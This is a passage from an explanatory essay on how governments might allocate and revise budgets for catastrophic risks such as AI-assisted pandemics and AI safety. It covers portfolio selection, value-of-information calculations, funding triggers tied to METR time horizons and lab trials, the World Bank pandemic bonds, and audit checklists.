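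The general rule is that benefits add and costs multiply. Suppose society would give up at most a share *w* of its consumption to avert a catastrophe, and averting it costs a share *τ*. With the same measure of welfare, the benefit is *B* = *w*/(1 − *w*) and the cost is *K* = *τ*/(1 − *τ*). The government should choose the set of catastrophes for which this ratio is highest:

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

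Starting with the best project and working down the list can give the wrong answer, because the project that looks best alone may not belong in the best set. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. The first project looks best alone, with a ratio of 1.33 on the measure used to compare sets of projects. But the ratio is 1.37 for all three together and 1.41 for the second and third without the first.

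Martin and Pindyck also estimate rough numbers for seven dangers. With the welfare measure above, society should avert five of them, including pandemics and bioterrorism but not climate catastrophe. If people are considerably more averse to becoming poor, the list includes climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism. The paper assumes that a biological attack would kill few people and mostly disrupt the economy, so this result isn't a reason to cut biosecurity.

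This doesn't change the choice in the allocation example, because $200 million is less than a thousandth of 1% of American GDP, too little to make anyone noticeably poorer. But it matters a great deal in the national example. If a country already spent 23.2% of its GDP on AI safety, losing another dollar would hurt its residents about 1.7 times as much as it would without that spending, under Jones's assumptions. A pandemic programme would then have to save about 1.7 times as many lives per dollar to be worth funding.

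Many small projects can together cause the same problem. If a society faced a long list of dangers, and averting each one cost 1.5% of consumption and brought a benefit worth 2%, it should avert only about 17 of them.

A single programme may also reduce several dangers. Measures against nuclear terrorism may help prevent bioterrorism, for example, and Martin and Pindyck would then treat averting both as one project with one cost. A budget office that assigns the two dangers to separate departments could reject a programme whose combined benefits justify funding it.

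### How forecasters would divide the money

The 2022 tournament asked participants to divide resources between catastrophic risks in three ways:

- an extra $10,000
- the time of 100 new researchers
- $50 billion, in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks

Hadshar reports the answers from surveys before and after the tournament. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on every question, except that after the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second for the $50 billion.

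The two groups agreed on this although the AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. People with such different estimates can agree because the best way to divide a fixed sum depends on how the risks compare with each other. In the allocation example, someone who thought both kinds of epidemic were ten times as likely would make the same choice between the programmes. The superforecasters' estimate for AI was still about five times their estimate for nuclear weapons and 38 times their estimate for engineered pathogens.

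They estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, which may be why nuclear risk came first for the $50 billion. Hadshar's alternative explanation is that they thought AI deserved less money overall than nuclear risk but was receiving too little at the time. In that case, the next $10,000 would do more good in AI, even if the ideal total for AI was smaller.

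The questions about extra money and researchers are the relevant ones for an agency deciding where to spend its next dollar. The answers are evidence that people can disagree almost tenfold about a danger and still agree that it should come first. But they date from 2022, when AI safety received much less money, and the tournament had recruited some of its experts from organisations that work on existential risk. The questions also covered only catastrophic risks, so participants had no reason to consider how a vaccine factory would help control ordinary epidemics.

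## Revising the budget as evidence arrives

In the allocation example, an agency that linearly pools its two experts' estimates puts all $200 million into prevention. If the less worried expert is right, spending it on resilience would have been worth $350 million a year more. Before committing the money, the agency might ask how much it should pay to find out which expert is right.

### What research is worth

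Economists call the answer the *value of information*. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define it as the expected net benefit of deciding with the new information, minus the expected net benefit of the best decision available without it. If the agency could learn all the facts, θ, the formula would be

value = E[max*ₐ* NB*ₐ*(θ)] − max*ₐ* E[NB*ₐ*(θ)]

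where NB*ₐ*(θ) is the net benefit of option *a*. In the first term, the agency learns the facts and then picks an option. In the second, it picks one option and keeps it whatever the facts are. Both programmes cost $200 million, so comparing their benefits is enough:

| Plan | Benefit if *p* is 0.1% | Benefit if *p* is 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fund prevention | $200 million | $2,000 million | $1,100 million |
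| Always fund resilience | $550 million | $1,000 million | $775 million |
| Learn *p*, then choose | $550 million | $2,000 million | $1,275 million |

With equal weights on the experts, learning *p* is worth $175 million a year.

That is an upper limit, because no study could reveal *p* exactly. Suppose a study would identify the right expert 80% of the time. If it favored the less worried expert, resilience would be worth $640 million on average and prevention $560 million, so the agency would switch to resilience. The study would therefore be worth $40 million a year, less than a quarter of the value of certainty. A study that was right less than 74% of the time would be worth nothing, because the agency would fund prevention regardless of the result.

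As Jackson and colleagues point out, information has value only if it changes the decision. If the two experts put *p* at 0.5% and 5%, they would still disagree tenfold, but prevention would be better at both estimates, so nobody should pay to resolve the disagreement for this decision. Similarly, if the agency uses the linear pool of 0.55% and thinks the annual chance of a natural epidemic is between 0.5% and 1.5%, prevention is better across that whole range. Narrowing the range is worth nothing here, though it might matter a lot to an agency deciding how many vaccine factories to build.

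Research on the programmes can be almost as valuable as research on the danger. If prevention is equally likely to cut *p* by 10% or 30%, learning the true figure is worth about $113 million a year, and an evaluation might find it within a few years. This value can't be added to the value of learning *p*, because once the agency knew *p*, learning the programme's effect would no longer improve its choice.

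Splitting the money also makes research less valuable. When half the money buys two-thirds of each programme's effect, an even split is worth $1,226 million on average. If the agency can choose only between that split and the two single programmes, learning *p* is worth about $49 million.

### When to wait and when to start

Suppose the agency will learn *p* after one year and is planning for ten. These are the expected benefits after subtracting the cost of the programmes, without discounting:

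| Plan | Net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Commit to prevention for all ten years | $9.0 billion |
| Spend nothing for a year, then choose | $9.7 billion |
| Start prevention now, then switch if necessary | $10.6 billion, minus half the cost of switching |

Waiting is better than making a commitment the agency can't undo only if the evidence that resolves the uncertainty arrives within about 19 months. Starting now under a contract the agency can leave is better than waiting, unless switching costs more than $1.8 billion, or nine years' budget. An unsure agency should therefore usually look for such a contract rather than postpone the programme.

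Long lead times strengthen the case for starting before the evidence is clear. If a laboratory takes three years to build and staff, an agency that waits for clear evidence of danger will face that danger for three years without one. An agency can sometimes secure the slow parts early, such as the site, the permits and a small trained team, and leave the rest until later.

Restarting a programme costs money, which is a reason not to close it as soon as the estimated risk falls. The example programme breaks even at an annual risk of 0.2% and loses $50 million a year at 0.15%. If reopening it would cost $300 million, the agency should close it only if it expects the risk to stay that low for more than six years. The forecasters in the laboratory trial lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2% in three months, and an agency that adjusted its budget after every such change would spend much of the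 money on hiring and firing.

Irreversible harm is a different problem from irreversible spending. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back and the damage continues. Society starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming and lowers it as time passes without one:

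dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's illustration, the probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster (μ) starts at 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average (a rate λ of 0.05 a year). Ten years without a disaster lower μ to about 13%, and forty lower it to about 3%. If the disaster happened, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and damages would be between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, over about 40 years if it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

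If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more promising technology should be adopted more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

This assumes that society learns about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers harms that appear only when people use the technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period for two periods, with no discounting, and has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But using it reveals whether it is harmful, and there is a 70% chance that it is safe and society gains another 1 in the second period, so the trial is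 worth 0.5 overall. If society could not stop after discovering the harm, the same trial would be worth −0.4.

Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might both help people learn and increase the risk. For the worst catastrophes their assumption seems safer, since nobody can learn from an extinction. Gans's assumption fits the agency's own programmes better. An unbuilt detection network produces no evidence about whether such networks work, and the agency can close one that fails. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to start protective programmes early and small, even when it is also a reason to delay a dangerous use of AI.

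### A budget with triggers

An agency can decide in advance how evidence will change its spending. It sets a base sum that it will spend in any case, keeps a reserve, and names the observations that will release or withdraw money. Suppose the agency in the allocation example uses geometric pooling, which gives a near tie, and so divides its base evenly:

| Part of the budget | Sum a year | Rule |
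|---|---|---|
| Prevention base | $75 million | Withdraw it if an evaluation finds that the programme cuts *p* by less than 10% |
| Resilience base | $75 million | Spend it every year |
| Reserve | $50 million | Give it to prevention if a trigger fires by 30 September, and otherwise to resilience |

If the effect is below 10%, resilience is better on either expert's estimate, so the withdrawal rule doesn't depend on which estimate is right. The reserve has a default use because leaving $50 million unspent for a year would give up about $165 million in benefits at the pooled estimate.

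Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that organisations should publish both the signal and the reasoning that leads from it to an action, so that other bodies can prepare responses that fit. Mengesha also warns that false alarms destroy a trigger's credibility, missed alarms let harm build up, and indicators become occasional check-ins if nobody pays to maintain them. The base sum should therefore include the cost of measurement.

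### A trigger from the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues report that the laboratory trial's forecasters would raise their median estimate of annual outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI, instead of 5%, completed the core tasks in a repeat of the trial. If half succeeded, the median would be 1.3%.

AI raises the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, and this increase of 0.4 percentage points exceeds the 0.33 points at which prevention overtakes resilience. Linear interpolation between the forecasters' answers puts the added risk at 0.33 points when about 22% of novices succeed. The agency could therefore release its reserve to prevention if at least 17 of 77 novices with AI complete the tasks while the success rate without AI stays near 5%.

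If AI had raised the success rate to 25%, a trial of this size would still fall short of 17 successes about one time in four. With a true rate of 11%, the forecasters' median for a repeat in 2030, the trigger would fire falsely in fewer than one in 200 trials.

Their median estimate for a repeat in 2026 was only 7%, so they don't expect this trigger to fire soon. The trigger is also useful only to an agency that has money outside prevention, because one that had already put everything into prevention would learn something about the danger but have no money to move.

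### A trigger from the pace of AI

Suppose an AI safety programme breaks even when the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.4%. In the two Wave 9 scenarios, that chance is 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If these are the only possibilities, the agency should fund the programme once the probability of rapid progress passes about 35%. It can ask forecasters now which observations would raise their probability of rapid progress above 35%, and use one of those observations as the trigger for funding.

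An obvious candidate is the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update put the leading models at about a working week, and that the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. At that rate, models would reach a trigger set at four weeks of work in about seven months, which might be before an agency on an annual budget cycle had approved the reserve.

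The agency would have to specify the measure carefully:

- METR's tests change. In its January 2026 version, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The trigger should name a version.
- The estimates are imprecise. The upper bound for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the current rate.
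- Equal multiples are not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- Results can come late or not at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may lead it to skip some models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If measurement fails because models have become too capable for the tests, a missing result is some evidence of rapid progress. I would therefore release the money when no result arrives by the deadline, unless the agency can show that the result is missing for another reason.

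Anthropic's safety policy already has a trigger based on pace, which applies when AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks the evidence shows it already has. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range, so whether it has been met depends on whether the central estimate or the lower bound counts.

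An outside agency could not have settled the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government that wants to tie funding to a company's internal progress first needs a right to see the data.

Waiting for a smaller disaster avoids these measurement problems but could take too long. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts when AI would first cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, if it ever did, and they gave even odds that it would happen by 2035. Even simple events need exact wording. The same survey asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. Days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this did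 not count because the company had already released them.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The best-known trigger for pandemic funding released the money too late. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money quickly to the poorest countries. It funded the facility partly through bonds whose investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met preset conditions (World Bank, 2017). The bonds and related insurance contracts provided up to $425 million of cover.

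The bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said that year that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) contrasts this promise with the conditions in the bonds' 386-page prospectus. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions for a coronavirus payout: at least 250 deaths in developing countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, exponential growth in cases and a wait of at least 12 weeks. All of these had to hold at once, so payment had to wait for the last one to be met.

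| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June 2017 | The World Bank launches the bonds |
| July 2019 | Ebola deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo reach about 1,700, and the insurance pays nothing |
| 31 December 2019 | China reports the outbreak later named Covid-19 |
| 9 April 2020 | Earliest date on which the rules could have allowed a payment |
| 17 April 2020 | The calculation agent reports that Covid-19 has met every condition |
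| 27 April 2020 | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| 30 September 2020 | The last of the money has reached them |

*The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Congolese outbreak failed the test because fewer than 20 people had died in a second country. For Covid-19, 118 days passed between China's report and the allocation. Such a delay can make a response much more expensive. The Center for Global Development reports that the estimated cost of an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic rose from $5 million in the first month to $490 million four months later.

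In the bank's defence, the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported Covid-19 cases when the conditions were met. The insurance also paid out more than the $107.2 million that donors had spent on premiums. But it was meant to stop outbreaks early, and a death count is a poor trigger for that because people die weeks after they are infected. The bank did not renew the cover when it ended in July 2020.

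The same facility had a contingency fund that worked better. A committee could release cash at its own discretion, usually within days of approving a request, and the fund paid $61.4 million towards the Congolese outbreaks in 2018 and 2019. But a committee can hesitate or favour its friends. A reasonable compromise is to let a committee release part of a reserve early and have a fixed trigger release the rest if the committee does nothing.

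Preset triggers work well for some other disasters. *Innovative health financing for refugees* describes a Caribbean insurance pool that pays governments within two weeks of an earthquake, cyclone or extreme rainfall. Instruments can measure these events within hours, but an outbreak's recorded death toll depends on how many deaths an overstretched health service can count.

Multi-year settlements address the opposite danger, that a government will lose interest in quiet years. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation sells bonds backed by legally binding pledges from 11 governments, some lasting until 2037. Tacheva and colleagues report that the facility had raised about $9.7 billion by June 2024, though they criticise its fees and the profits it gives investors. Long pledges suit laboratories and trained staff better than AI safety projects that could be out of date in two years,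 so a settlement should guarantee the total and let the agency move money within it.

A rich country can usually borrow in an emergency, so its agencies may have less need for stored cash than for permission to spend. Under a stopgap funding law like the current American one, a trigger could not release money for a new programme unless Congress had already approved the programme.

### What an auditor should look for

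An auditor does not need to know the true probability to find a badly made budget. Most of the errors show up when the auditor changes one input or asks for a date:

| Error | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed time periods | A risk up to 2100 appears beside an annual cost | Convert every figure to the years the spending affects |
| Experts chosen for their answer | The agency has no selection rule, or wrote it after seeing estimates | Recalculate with each group of experts left out |
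| Pooling rule chosen after the result | The rule has no date, or differs from last year's without a reason | Run the other rules and see whether the decision changes |
| A worst case no one can defend | The highest estimate has no named source and no account of how the disaster would happen | Remove it and recalculate |
| Unstated effectiveness | The case gives the size of the danger but not the share the money would remove | Calculate the share needed to break even |

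Even a reputable summary can lead with a figure for a different period from the one a budget covers. The Forecasting Research Institute's headline for Wave 9 is that rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe about five times as likely, but an agency setting a three-year budget needs the twelvefold figure for 2030.

An agency can change its estimate unintentionally by consulting different experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Panels of safety researchers and general AI researchers would therefore probably give different estimates, and an official who knew this could choose the panel likely to support the budget they wanted.

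It is easy to overlook effectiveness because many good studies of risk do not cover it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking reflects how dangerous the experts think each risk is, not how easily anyone could reduce it. A department that cites the ranking to justify funding a programme still has to show what the programme would do to reduce the risk.

### The record to publish

An agency can put everything an auditor needs on one page and publish it with the budget figure. If it has no answer for a row, it should leave the row blank rather than delete it. For the allocation example, the record might read:

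| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and period | An epidemic costing $1 trillion that someone causes with the help of AI; chance per year |
| Estimates | 0.1% and 1%, with each expert's name, assumptions and reason for selection |
| Rule | Geometric pooling with equal weights, giving 0.32%; adopted before the estimates arrived |
| Assumed effects | Prevention cuts this risk by 20%; resilience cuts losses from all epidemics by 5%; no direct evidence for either |
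| Switching point | Prevention is better above 0.33% |
| Other rules | Linear pooling, maxmin expected utility and minimax regret favour prevention |
| Decision | $75 million for each programme and a reserve of $50 million |
| What would change it | At least 17 of 77 novices succeed in a repeat trial, or prevention proves less than half as effective as assumed |
| Next review | 30 September, with the name of the official responsible |
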